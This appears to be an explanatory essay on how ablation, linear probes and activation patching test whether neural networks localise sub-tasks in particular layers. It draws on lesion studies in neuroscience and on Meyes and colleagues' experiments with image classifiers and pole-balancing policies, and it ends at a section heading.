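# Whether neural networks localise sub-tasks in particular layers or distribute them

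## What it means for a layer to hold a sub-task

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the brightness values of a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the details of these steps by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each part influences the next, until the outputs are mostly right. A trained network often does many things. One network tells a thousand kinds of object apart, and another steers a simulated robot to a key, then to a door, then through it. Researchers trying to understand, repair or check such a network want to know whether each ability sits in a particular part of it and, if so, where.

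A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers produced by the previous layer and computes a new list from it. The elements of a layer are called units. In the simplest networks, a unit is a single neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, use filters instead. A filter slides a small pattern of weights across the image and produces a map of values, called a channel, with one value for each position. The whole filter counts as one unit. A unit's activation is the value it takes for a given input.

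Many deep networks also have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, so the layer computes only a correction to its input. After twenty such layers, the result is the original input plus twenty corrections. Whatever layer 3 adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so information found at layer 20 may have come from a much earlier layer. If a researcher deletes one layer's correction, the other nineteen remain, whereas the same deletion in a network without residual connections would cut off all later layers.

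A policy is a network that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes, for example to control a robot or play a game. It runs repeatedly, and each action changes the world and therefore affects the next observation. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in it is the return. An early mistake may prevent the agent from reaching the situations where it would use its later skills, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next. The return is a single number, so it is not enough to identify which skill failed.

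### Sub-tasks, and what it would take to localise one

A sub-task is a part of the overall job that one can name and score separately. Recognising the digit 7 is a sub-task of reading handwritten digits, scored by the share of 7s that the network labels correctly. Detecting a visual concept such as "car" can also be a sub-task. The network may use the concept to reach many different answers, and it need not have been a training target. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Nick Cammarata and co-workers found, through methodical inspection by hand, groups of units that detect cars by combining units for different car parts.

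In the third example, the sub-tasks come one after the other. A pole hangs from a cart on a rail, and the policy must move the cart to swing the pole up, then balance it. The physics gives some reason to treat these as separate skills. *Hybrid system identification using switching density networks* (2019) describes a standard controller for this sort of pendulum, with separate modes for pumping energy into the swing and for holding the pendulum upright once it is near the vertical. Swinging up is therefore a sub-goal, meaning a sub-task that the agent must finish before the next one begins. To score balancing on its own, an experimenter has to start the pole upright.

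In the purest case, a layer or group of units holds one of these sub-tasks when it is needed for that sub-task, no other part of the network does the same job, and it does nothing else. These conditions come from an idealised modular network that Hod and colleagues described before testing how closely groups of units in real classifiers approach it.

Each condition can fail in a different way. If the network still recognises 7s after a researcher switches off the supposed "7 group", it did not need that group, at least while everything else was working. But a second group may have been doing the same job. Switching off either one alone would then change little, and a researcher who tests them only one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. A group that the network does need for 7s may also matter for 1s, which share a long stroke with 7s. That group is not specifically a part for 7s, even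 if nothing else in the network can replace it.

Real networks can meet these conditions to different degrees, which is why Hod and colleagues define specialisation as a matter of extent. At one extreme, a digit reader might have a layer of 100 units in which each of the ten digits has ten units to itself, so that switching off one set of ten stops the network recognising one digit and doesn't affect the other nine. At the other extreme, every unit contributes a little to every digit, and losing any ten units lowers accuracy on each digit by a point or two. In an intermediate case, losing a set of ten units might lower accuracy by forty points on 7s, fifteen on 1s and two on each of the other digits. People argue over whether to call that localised or distributed, but the three accuracy drops are more informative than either label.

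Whether a sub-task counts as localised also depends on the size of the parts being considered. Recognising 7s might depend on one layer far more than on any other, yet involve every unit in that layer. The sub-task would then be localised in one layer but distributed across that layer's units. Quite a few apparent disagreements come from people looking at different scales.

### Reading, damaging and redirecting

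The sentence "layer 5 represents the angle of the pole" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models, places such statements on a spectrum from the weak claim that one can extract a correlated signal to the strong claim that editing the signal steers the model. When asking where a sub-task sits, it helps to distinguish three claims.

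In the weakest sense, a layer holds a fact if someone can read the fact from its activations. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to report the pole's angle from those activations, then tries it on new examples. Success shows that the information is present. But if the pole is usually upright by the fifth second, the probe could score well by detecting how much time has passed. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* therefore distinguishes weak decodability, where the test examples resemble the training examples, from strong decodability, where the same probe must still work after the experimenter alters the inputs on which the fact depends.

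A different claim is that damaging the layer harms the sub-task. For example, the policy can no longer balance the pole when the layer, or some of its units, is switched off. This is a claim about cause and effect, which a probe cannot establish. But *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), a study of components in language models, points out that necessity does not identify what information a component carries or why the model needs it. A layer that only kept the activations within a workable range would be necessary for balancing and for everything else the policy does.

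The third claim is that changing the layer redirects the sub-task. To test this, the researcher changes the activations to what they would be if the pole leaned left, when it actually leans right, and checks whether the cart moves as it would for a pole leaning left. This prediction is far more specific than "performance gets worse". In a more demanding version, the researcher inserts an activation from one situation into another, and the answer must shift towards the first situation by more than it does with matched control insertions. Some of the components in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* passed the reading and damage tests but failed this one.

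In practice, probing and intervention can lead to different conclusions about what a layer does. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and co-workers introduced amnesic probing, which removes from a network the information that a probe has found and then measures how behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the outcome as showing that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. Probes can also mislead about location. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a model in which a full probe succeeds at every layer but intervention has its largest single-layer effect at layer 5. The probe alone would have suggested that the information was distributed. In a second model, BAGEL, the probe succeeded only in certain layers, and intervening along the single direction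 tested had no effect.

Redirection is the strongest evidence of the three, but it is weak when an experimenter replaces the entire contents of a layer just before the output. The output will then follow the replacement because the later layers have no other input. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises this objection to its own exploratory experiment on a language model, and does not conclude that it isolated a variable that makes the decision.

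Reading a fact from a layer establishes none of the three conditions. Damaging a part tests whether it is needed and, if the researcher also scores the other sub-tasks, whether it does anything else. The hardest condition to test is whether some other part could do the same job, because that requires damaging several parts at once.

### Lesions, rats and patterns of activity

Reasoning from damage is much older than computers. In April 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a man named Leborgne, who had lost his speech at about thirty and had lived in the Bicêtre hospital for twenty-one years. Leborgne understood almost everything said to him and could show the time on a watch, but he answered nearly every question with the syllable "tan". He died within days, and the autopsy found extensive damage to the left frontal lobe. By then the disease had spread well beyond one spot and had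 also paralysed his right side. Because speech had failed about ten years before any paralysis, Broca concluded that the most likely seat of speech was the place where the damage had probably begun, the second or third fold of the frontal lobe.

Broca also said in advance what would count as evidence. If damage to any fold of any lobe could abolish speech, speech was not localised. If the damage was always in the same fold, speech was localised in that fold. If it was always in the same lobe but in varying folds, the brain localised its faculties only by region. He thought his case made it extremely probable that speech was localised in the frontal lobe, but left the particular fold undecided.

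In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) studied 134 people who had survived strokes in the left frontal lobe. Lasting speech problems followed damage to a nearby tract of white matter, the brain's long-range wiring. Knowing how much of Broca's area was damaged did not improve the prediction of these problems. Strokes tend to injure neighbouring tissue together, and the tract had also been damaged in Broca's two historic patients. The study leaves open a role for Broca's area in normal speech, but it undermines the inference that a part of the brain held an ability because the ability was lost when that part was damaged.

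Experiments on rats suggested the opposite. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that small injuries to the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, caused no symptoms or only temporary ones, and that after larger injuries, memory loss grew with the amount of tissue destroyed and, within wide limits, did not depend on the injury's location. Lashley recognised that the cells serving a habit might be scattered widely and evenly, or that there might be no specialised cells at all. Newer evidence favours wide but uneven scattering. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, mapped 247 regions of the mouse brain and identified 117 as probably holding part of one fear memory. Stimulating the relevant cells in several of these regions made the mice freeze as if they remembered, but the same procedure in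 the primary visual area did not.

In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, turned Lashley's observation into a design. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, which give each entity its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. Ten on-off units can represent ten things locally, but they have 1,024 possible patterns of activity. Sharing units also makes a network generalise. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, adjusting the connections to store the fact that chimpanzees like onions also strengthens the association between gorillas and liking onions. But because each connection helps store many patterns, no particular item is kept in one identifiable place.

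Hinton and colleagues thought distributed representations were compatible with the evidence from brain lesions. They expected separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module, which they called "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A neural network could be organised the same way, with each layer as a module.

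Researchers later deliberately applied the lesion method to trained networks. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) compares its procedure to removing small groups of neurons from the motor cortex one after another. The study divided one layer of a robot-steering network into ten groups, switched them off in turn, and looked for changes in the output. If a group helped to turn the robot left, removing it should change the response to pictures of wires that bend left.

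Researchers have since interpreted such experiments in three ways. On the localisation view, particular layers or small groups of units carry out particular sub-tasks, as Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) proposed in *How Do You Act?* for swinging up a pole and controlling the cart beneath it. On the distribution view, many parts of the network carry out each sub-task jointly, and each part also serves other sub-tasks. On the view of successive stages, each layer takes the work one step further, so a layer that seems to carry out a sub-task may only be where the information needed for it becomes available.

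## How ablation, probing and activation patching look for a sub-task

All three methods work on a network that has finished training. A probe only reads activations. Ablation and activation patching overwrite some of them while the network runs, and the researcher measures how far the output moves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods for language models, write both kinds of overwriting as one formula:

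effect of a part = F(with the part's activation replaced) − F(with the network left alone)

F is any single number that describes the output, such as the score for the right answer or the force that a policy applies to a cart. Ablation uses a replacement that carries no information about the current input, while patching takes the replacement from a second input that the researcher chooses.

### Switching parts off

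An ablation experiment begins with the intact network's score on each sub-task. The researcher then picks a part, which may be one unit, half a layer or a whole layer, and runs the network on the same inputs while overwriting that part's activations. The part's importance for a sub-task is the score lost:

importance = score of the intact network − score with the part switched off

In convolutional networks, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, 2018) switched a filter off at every position in the image by overwriting its whole channel. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (*Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, 2020) instead set to zero the weights leading into a unit and the constant added to its sum. This has the same effect because their units output zero when the sum is zero.

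If a(x) is the part's activation for input x, the usual replacements are these:

| Method | What replaces a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of a over many inputs |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that disturbs the output least on average |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last of these because replacing a part's activation can harm the network's performance in two ways. It deletes the part's information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by giving them a value that belongs to a different input or contradicts information from the rest of the network. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 for most digits and 6 for the digit 7. Setting it to zero deletes the difference of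 1 that distinguishes a 7, but it also shifts the next layer's input by 5 or 6, perhaps into a range that never occurred in training.

A constant carries no information about the input, so any damage beyond what the best constant causes must come from spoofing. Li and Janson measured this excess in GPT-2-small, a small language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. Most of the importance found with these common methods was therefore an effect of the replacement value.

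No single replacement for an ablated part's output is the least disruptive in every network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual argument for the mean, that every part of a network with residual connections adds to a shared sum, and a sudden zero can push later parts out of their normal range. Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in their image classifiers, where the mean did more damage than zero. Their units output zero whenever their summed input is negative, so zero may have been within the normal range of inputs to the layers above. A result is safer if it holds under two or three replacements.

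The result of an ablation also depends on how many units are removed. Meyes and colleagues switched off between 10% and 50% of the units in one layer. The smaller amounts barely changed accuracy, so they reported the results for 50%. The drop in accuracy also depends on which half is switched off, so they averaged over 100 random halves. Morcos and colleagues removed units until none were left, plotted accuracy against the number removed, and repeated this in ten random orders. A network whose accuracy falls faster relies more on individual units.

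Removing a whole layer is informative mainly in networks with residual connections. In other networks, it cuts later layers off from the input, so every layer looks indispensable. A milder test resets the layer to its initial weights, so it still computes a function of its input.

The timing of an ablation matters too when the network is a policy. Switching off units that serve only to swing the pole up will also ruin the balancing score, unless the trial starts with the pole upright or the researcher waits until it is upright before switching them off.

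### Class selectivity

Ablating every unit in turn takes a great many runs. A cheaper way to find candidates is to ask which inputs make a unit active. Morcos and colleagues adapted an index from neuroscience for this. They averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class, then compared the highest class average with the mean over all the other classes:

class selectivity = (highest class mean − mean of the others) / (highest class mean + mean of the others)

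For units whose activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, when the unit's average activation is the same for every class, to 1, when the unit is active for only one class. A unit that averages 8 on pictures of 7s and 2 on the other digits scores (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. A unit that averages 0.08 and 0.02 gets the same score, although its activations are a hundred times smaller.

The index can mislead in both directions. If a unit averages 9 for 7s, 9 for 1s and 0 for the other eight digits, its mean across the nine digits other than 7 is 1. Its index is then 0.8, which is high even though the unit responds equally to two digits. Conversely, Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class scores low.

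The index also does not measure whether the network needs the unit. To measure this, Meyes and colleagues used the same formula but replaced the average activation with the change in each class's accuracy after ablation. A unit can then be selective in its activity, in the effect of its removal on accuracy, in both or in neither.

### Reading a layer with a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The researcher trains each probe on the recorded activations of one layer, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The probe's formula is

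predicted probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

where h is the list of activations, W holds one row of weights for each possible answer, and b holds one constant for each answer. The probe multiplies, adds, and gets a score for each answer. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The researcher measures accuracy on inputs that the probe has not seen, then trains a new probe for the next layer.

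This probe is linear, so it can only compute weighted sums of the activations. High accuracy shows that such a sum is enough to separate the answers, but the information may still be present when accuracy is low. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as a page of codes. The codes contain at least as much information, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in them. A layer cannot add information about the input that its own input lacked, so if a probe for the pole's angle fails at layer 2 and succeeds at layer 6, the layers in between have put the angle into a form that a linear probe can decode.

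A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether an accuracy of 87.8 is high or low. If the pole is upright in 85% of the recordings, a probe that always answers "upright" scores 85%. Another useful comparison is with an untrained network. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a digit classifier before any training, and the error still fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through layers with random weights, so the probes reached 98% accuracy before the network had learned anything.

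The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can get right only by memorising. They subtracted one accuracy from the other:

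probe selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of only 4.5 points, so its near-perfect accuracy on the real labels was only weak evidence about ELMo. This difference is unrelated to class selectivity, which describes a unit.

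The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but their selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to recognise, and so their labels easier to memorise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still gives this subtraction as the standard check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied a version of it to networks that track whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences scored within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected by chance, while probes trained on the correct labels scored at least 99.97%. Such a result rules out memorisation by the probe, but Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property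 that was no use for the network's own task.

### Copying activations from another run

For activation patching, the researcher needs two inputs that call for different outputs. Suppose the policy pushes the cart towards the side to which the pole leans. In the clean run the pole leans right, and the policy pushes with a force of +4. In the donor run the pole leans left, the policy pushes with −4, and the researcher saves the activations of one layer. The researcher then repeats the clean run but overwrites that layer's activations with the saved ones. The measured change, as a share of the largest change expected, is

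patching effect = (clean output − patched output) / (clean output − donor output)

If the patched policy pushes with +2, the effect is (4 − 2) / (4 + 4) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the patch did not change the output, and 1 means the output matches that of the donor run.

Researchers can also copy activations the other way, from the clean run into the other run. In an example from Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the other prompt names the Colosseum. They measure how much of the answer "Paris" returns by the logit difference, the network's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome", scaled so that 0 is the unpatched Colosseum run and 1 is the clean run.

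The two directions of patching can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with three components, A, B and C, of which only C feeds the output. If C needs both A and B to be right, spoiling either one breaks the answer, but restoring either one alone to a spoiled run does not fix it. If C needs only one of them, restoring either one fixes the answer, but spoiling either one alone does not break it. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss A and B in one of these two circuits.

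Patching traces only what differs between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". A donor prompt about the Louvre will reveal the parts that handle the landmark, while an Italian version of the original will reveal the parts that handle the language. Patching a part that does the same work for both inputs has no effect, even if the network needs that part, whereas ablation would expose it. The donor should also be a normal input. Zhang and Nanda advise against making one by adding random noise, which may put the network into states it never otherwise enters.

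### One signal in two layers

The methods can disagree even about a network small enough to check by hand. Imagine one that receives a picture of an arrow and must report its direction. A residual connection carries the picture past two layers, together with a running total that starts at 0. Each layer works directly from the picture and adds 1 to the total if the arrow points right, or −1 if it points left. The network answers "right" if the total exceeds 0.5, "left" if it is below −0.5, and otherwise gives no answer. For an arrow that points right, the tests come out as follows:

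| Test | Total | Outcome | Where the signal seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 = 2 | correct | |
| Set layer 1 to zero | 0 + 1 = 1 | correct | not in layer 1 |
| Set layer 2 to zero | 1 + 0 = 1 | correct | not in layer 2 |
| Set both to zero | 0 + 0 = 0 | no answer | in the pair |
| Probe after layer 1 | 1 | reads "right" | in layer 1 |
| Probe after layer 2 | 2 | reads "right" | present after layer 2 as well |
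| Patch −1 into layer 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | no answer | in layer 1 |
| Patch −1 into layer 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | no answer | in layer 2 |

Someone who ablated one layer at a time would conclude that neither layer matters. If they relied on the first successful probe instead, they would choose layer 1 and could not tell that layer 2 independently computes the same direction. Patching either layer has the same effect, 0.5, because it moves the total from 2 to 0, half the way to the −2 that a complete switch would produce.

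All of these measurements are correct. Zero ablation shows that the network can do without either signal. A patch of −1 replaces one layer's signal with an opposite one, which cancels the signal from the other layer. This is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, so the lost answer does not show that the network needed the patched layer. Researchers can also patch the running total instead of a single layer's contribution. Patching the total after layer 1 gives 0, but patching it after layer 2 gives −2 and changes the answer to "left", which makes it look as if layer 2 alone produced the answer.

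Scoring answers only as right or wrong can also hide a layer's contribution. Removing one layer halves the total from 2 to 1, but accuracy does not change because 1 is still above the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend a continuous score when searching for the parts involved.

The choice of replacement also affects the result. If three-quarters of the test arrows point right, each layer's mean signal is 0.5. Mean-ablating both layers then gives a total of 1 for every picture, so the network always answers "right". Accuracy falls only from 100% to 75%, although the network's answer no longer depends on the arrow's direction.

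### Double dissociation

Suppose that switching off a group of units stops a policy from swinging a pole up but not from balancing it. The group might be specialised for swinging up, but this result alone isn't enough to establish that, because swinging up might just be the harder skill, which any damage of that size would disrupt first.

A second group can separate them. In this invented example, the scores are percentages of successful trials, and each balancing trial starts with the pole upright:

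| | Swinging up | Balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 95 | 95 |
| Group 1 switched off | 40 | 93 |
| Group 2 switched off | 92 | 35 |

If swinging up were merely more fragile, damage that ruined balancing ought to ruin swinging up as well. Group 2 does the reverse. Nor can one group simply matter more than the other in general, because each does more damage than the other on one of the two skills. Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation, and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe it as the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience. They turn it into a number:

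index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two side losses

The index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger side loss, so one good result can't make up for a poor one. A negative result counts as 0. In the table, the intended losses are 55 and 60 points and the side losses are 2 and 3, so the index is 55 − 3 = 52 points, or 0.52.

Whether ablation can separate two tasks depends on what the researcher switches off. Saha and colleagues trained networks on eleven tasks and compared two of them, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. In one type of network, no choice of separate units that they tried gave an index above 0.08. They then switched off directions in the network's activity, which are weighted combinations of many units. Removing a direction leaves the rest of each unit's activity in place. The index rose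 to 0.47, so the two tasks were separable, but not by dividing up the units.

A double dissociation does not rule out parts that both skills share. A third group of parts, needed for both swinging up and balancing, would not show in the table. *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) argues that the same pattern in brain activity could also come from a single process, if two tasks require different amounts of it and one region is most active at low demand and another at high demand. The paper suggests varying a third factor, which for a policy could mean testing each skill at several levels of difficulty.

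### The controls a sound test needs

Removing any large part of a network is likely to do some harm, so the researcher has to compare the suspected part with random sets of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, drew their random sets from the rest of the network and matched them in the kinds of component as well as in number. They then calculated

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the suspected part) / intact accuracy

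If accuracy is 90% in the intact network, 75% with the random set removed and 30% with the suspected part removed, necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5. Without the random set as a comparison, the researcher would have attributed the whole 60-point fall to the suspected part. For probes, shuffled labels and untrained networks serve as the comparison.

A test also needs separate scores for each sub-task. If a digit classifier starts misreading every 7 but no other digit, its overall accuracy falls by about ten points, the same as if its accuracy on every digit fell by ten points. Hod and colleagues therefore recorded both the overall drop in accuracy and the range of the drops across classes, which is 100 points in the first case and 0 in the second.

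Li and Subramani's results show why comparison with random sets is not enough. They looked for the components behind six tasks in five language models. For most tasks, removing these components did more harm than removing a matched random set. They then compared the loss on each task from removing its own components with the average loss from removing those of each other task. The loss from removing a task's own components was larger by only 0.7 percentage points with one search method and by 5.4 with the other, so the components were important to nearly the same degree for every task. When they searched among individual neurons instead, removing a task's own set harmed performance on that task far more than removing another task's set.

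Finally, the researcher should train several copies of the network from different random starting weights and check whether each copy has such a group or layer. The units in the group may differ between copies, since unit 12 in one need not do the same job as unit 12 in another. The 100 random halves in Meyes and colleagues' experiment show how much the result depends on the units chosen, but not whether it would recur in another copy, because the experiment used only one trained network for each of its three sets of images. *Refit the Probe* used three trained copies, and Saha and colleagues used ten for one of their tasks. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that anyone checking a patching study should rerun part of it with other random seeds, scores and ways of altering the input.

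None of these controls reveals a backup like the one in the arrow network, and the number of combinations to test for backups grows quickly. A 50-layer network has 1,225 pairs of layers to remove and 19,600 sets of three. Researchers can test every pair of layers in a small network, but for units they have to rely on random samples or a good guess about which ones belong together.

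## The case for localisation in particular layers

Between 2018 and 2020, Richard Meyes and several co-workers made the case for localisation by layer in a series of ablation studies. According to an interview published by the Institute for Technologies and Management of Digital Transformation, the idea came from Meyes's earlier job at a neuroscience institute, where he studied how the brain processes vision. The group's evidence from image classifiers is fairly direct, because every class has its own score. The group drew a bolder conclusion from policies, that one layer of a small network held the skill of swinging up a pole and the next layer held that of controlling a cart.

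### Classes that depend on different layers

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied VGG-19, a large classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Working on one of its 16 convolutional layers at a time, they switched off groups of filters with similar weights, each group making up between 1% and 25% of the layer. Every filter served as the starting point for one group of each size, so a layer of 512 filters had 512 ablations per size. They measured both ordinary accuracy and a more lenient score, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses.

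Removing 10% of a layer's filters did much more harm in layers 33 and 46 than in any other layer. These are the eleventh and fifteenth convolutional layers, because the study's numbering also counts the steps between convolutions. The contrast was smaller at 25%, because removing filters from layers 7, 17 and 20 did much more harm than it had at 10%. Removing 25% of the filters in layer 40 did little harm.

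The better evidence for localisation concerns single classes, because a layer whose loss harms every class can be important without being where the network recognises any one of them. Removing 10% of the filters in layer 7 or 20 reduced accuracy on class 50 far more than on other classes, while removing 10% in layer 33 reduced it less. When 25% were removed, class 50 lost much more accuracy than the average class from damage to layer 14, but much less from damage to layer 17, the next convolutional layer. If class 50 had simply been fragile, it would have lost more than the average wherever the damage was. A double dissociation relies on this kind of reversal, and its appearance within one network is probably the best evidence in the series for localisation by layer.

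It is less clear how far this finding generalises. The study plots these profiles for five example classes out of 1,000, and it had only 50 test photographs per class, so one photograph can change a class's accuracy by two percentage points. Meyes and colleagues ran hundreds of ablations per layer, but they scored all of them on the same 50 photographs, so the number of ablations does not reduce the error from having so few photographs. Among 1,000 classes, some would be above the average in one layer and below it in another by chance. A simple check would be to compute a class's profile from 25 of its photographs and see whether the other 25 give the same profile.

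The group also tried to repair the damage. After removing a quarter of the filters in layer 33 or layer 46, they froze the earlier layers and trained the rest of the network further. One pass through the training photographs brought the lenient score back to within a point of the original. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the layer's filters, the shortfall stayed below four points. The job evidently does not require a whole layer of that size, but this doesn't contradict localisation in the original network, since the surviving filters and the later layers may have learned the work only during the further training.

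In 2020 the group turned to three much smaller classifiers of identical design, with three convolutional layers of 64 filters followed by two ordinary layers of 512 units. One learned to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, one the cursive Japanese characters in Kuzushiji-MNIST, and one the items of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. Intact, they were 99.0%, 95.3% and 91.2% accurate, respectively. For each layer, Meyes and colleagues switched off a random half 100 times and averaged the resulting loss for every class.

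In the digit network, 7 lost the most accuracy and 3 the least. The digits 2 and 7 depended most on the third convolutional layer, while 1, 8 and 9 drew more evenly on all three. So even the evidence from localisation's advocates shows that it is a matter of degree, since one network can localise some classes more than others. Meyes and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap between 7 and 3, but their averages can't show which is correct. The network may use more of its capacity for 7, or it may store 3 more redundantly, so that half a layer is enough.

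The largest contrast came from the network for Japanese characters, where one class lost 30.9 percentage points after an ablation in the first convolutional layer and another lost only 0.4. These figures seem to describe a single ablation, not the average of 100. They show that this layer, or the half of it that was removed, mattered far more to one class than to the other. They don't show that the network localises the more affected class there, because damage to any other layer might harm that class too.

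Meyes and colleagues examined whether some classes are simply more fragile than others. In the network for Japanese characters, the classes with more errors before the damage tended to lose more from it (a rank correlation of 0.6, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly). The correlation was 0.48 for clothing and 0.26 for digits. With only ten classes per network, none of these correlations is statistically significant, so fragility may still be part of the explanation.

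After the damage to the first convolutional layer of the same network, the classes remained about as distinct from one another in the later layers as before. The misclassified images scattered only in the output. Meyes and colleagues concluded that networks localise classes in specific layers or groups of neurons, but also wrote in the same paper that ablation affects the whole network "in a holistic manner". Both can be true. The damage was in one layer and its effect appeared several layers later, which makes it hard to attribute the lost ability to either place.

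The 2019 study also gives some idea of how much such maps vary between training runs. Alongside VGG-19, the group trained a small digit-recognition network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, in which some single units mattered mainly for one digit. They then trained 20 more copies from different starting weights. On average, the digits 1 and 4 depended on a few units in the first hidden layer, whereas 2 depended more evenly on units across that layer. Individual copies departed from this average, and the study describes the pattern as rather unique to each network. The study also found units that backed each other up. Removing both units of one pair made the network misread more than half of the 6s that it had still read correctly after losing either one alone.

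### Three control tasks and two layers

Meyes and colleagues then carried the method over to control in *How Do You Act?* (2020), using three standard exercises:

- In cart-pole swing-up, the policy swings a hanging pole up by moving the cart, then balances it.
- In pendulum swing-up there is no cart. The policy twists a pendulum about a fixed pivot until it points upwards, and holds it there.
- In cart-pole balance, the pole starts upright and the policy only has to keep it there by moving the cart.

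Each task had its own agent, trained for 800,000 time steps. The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good those actions are. The ablations were done on the actor, which is the policy. Its observations pass through a first layer of 400 units and a second of 300, which feeds the output that sets the action.

The intact agents earned returns of 886.4 in cart-pole swing-up, 1,000 in cart-pole balance, and −275.87 in pendulum swing-up, where the score counts penalties. To compare tasks, the group rescaled each task's returns so that the lowest became 0 and the intact agent's became 1.

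Each ablation set a block of neighbouring units in one layer to zero for a whole episode, and the return was recorded. The block then moved along by ten units for the next episode, until it had crossed the layer. Block sizes ranged from 5% to 90% of the layer. In the first layer, a 30% block covers 120 units and fits in 29 positions.

At 30%, most positions in the first layer lowered the return in both swing-up tasks, and none affected cart-pole balance. In the second layer, all but two of the ablations did serious harm in the two cart tasks. The pendulum agent suffered comparably from only a few. Some blocks even raised the return, which Meyes and colleagues took as a sign that certain units work against each other. Over the whole range of sizes, the results looked like this:

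| Task | Swing-up? | Cart? | Damage to the first layer | Damage to the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | yes | yes | slow, steady loss | sharp loss from small ablations |
| Pendulum swing-up | yes | no | slow, steady loss | little loss up to a third of the units |
| Cart-pole balance | no | yes | generally no loss up to half the units | sharp loss from small ablations |

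Damage to the first layer harms the two tasks that involve a swing-up, and damage to the second harms the two that involve a cart. Meyes and colleagues inferred from this that the first layer represents how to swing up the pole or pendulum and the second how to control the moving cart.

This argument is stronger than it may look, because the results count against two simpler explanations. If the second layer simply mattered more, the pendulum agent should have suffered most from damage there, but it did not. If swing-up were simply more fragile than balancing, the pendulum agent should have been more sensitive than the other agent in both layers, but it was more robust in the second. All six results match what the hypothesis predicts. The group also pointed to earlier findings of localised classes in image classifiers, though these may not apply to policies.

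### What three separate networks can show

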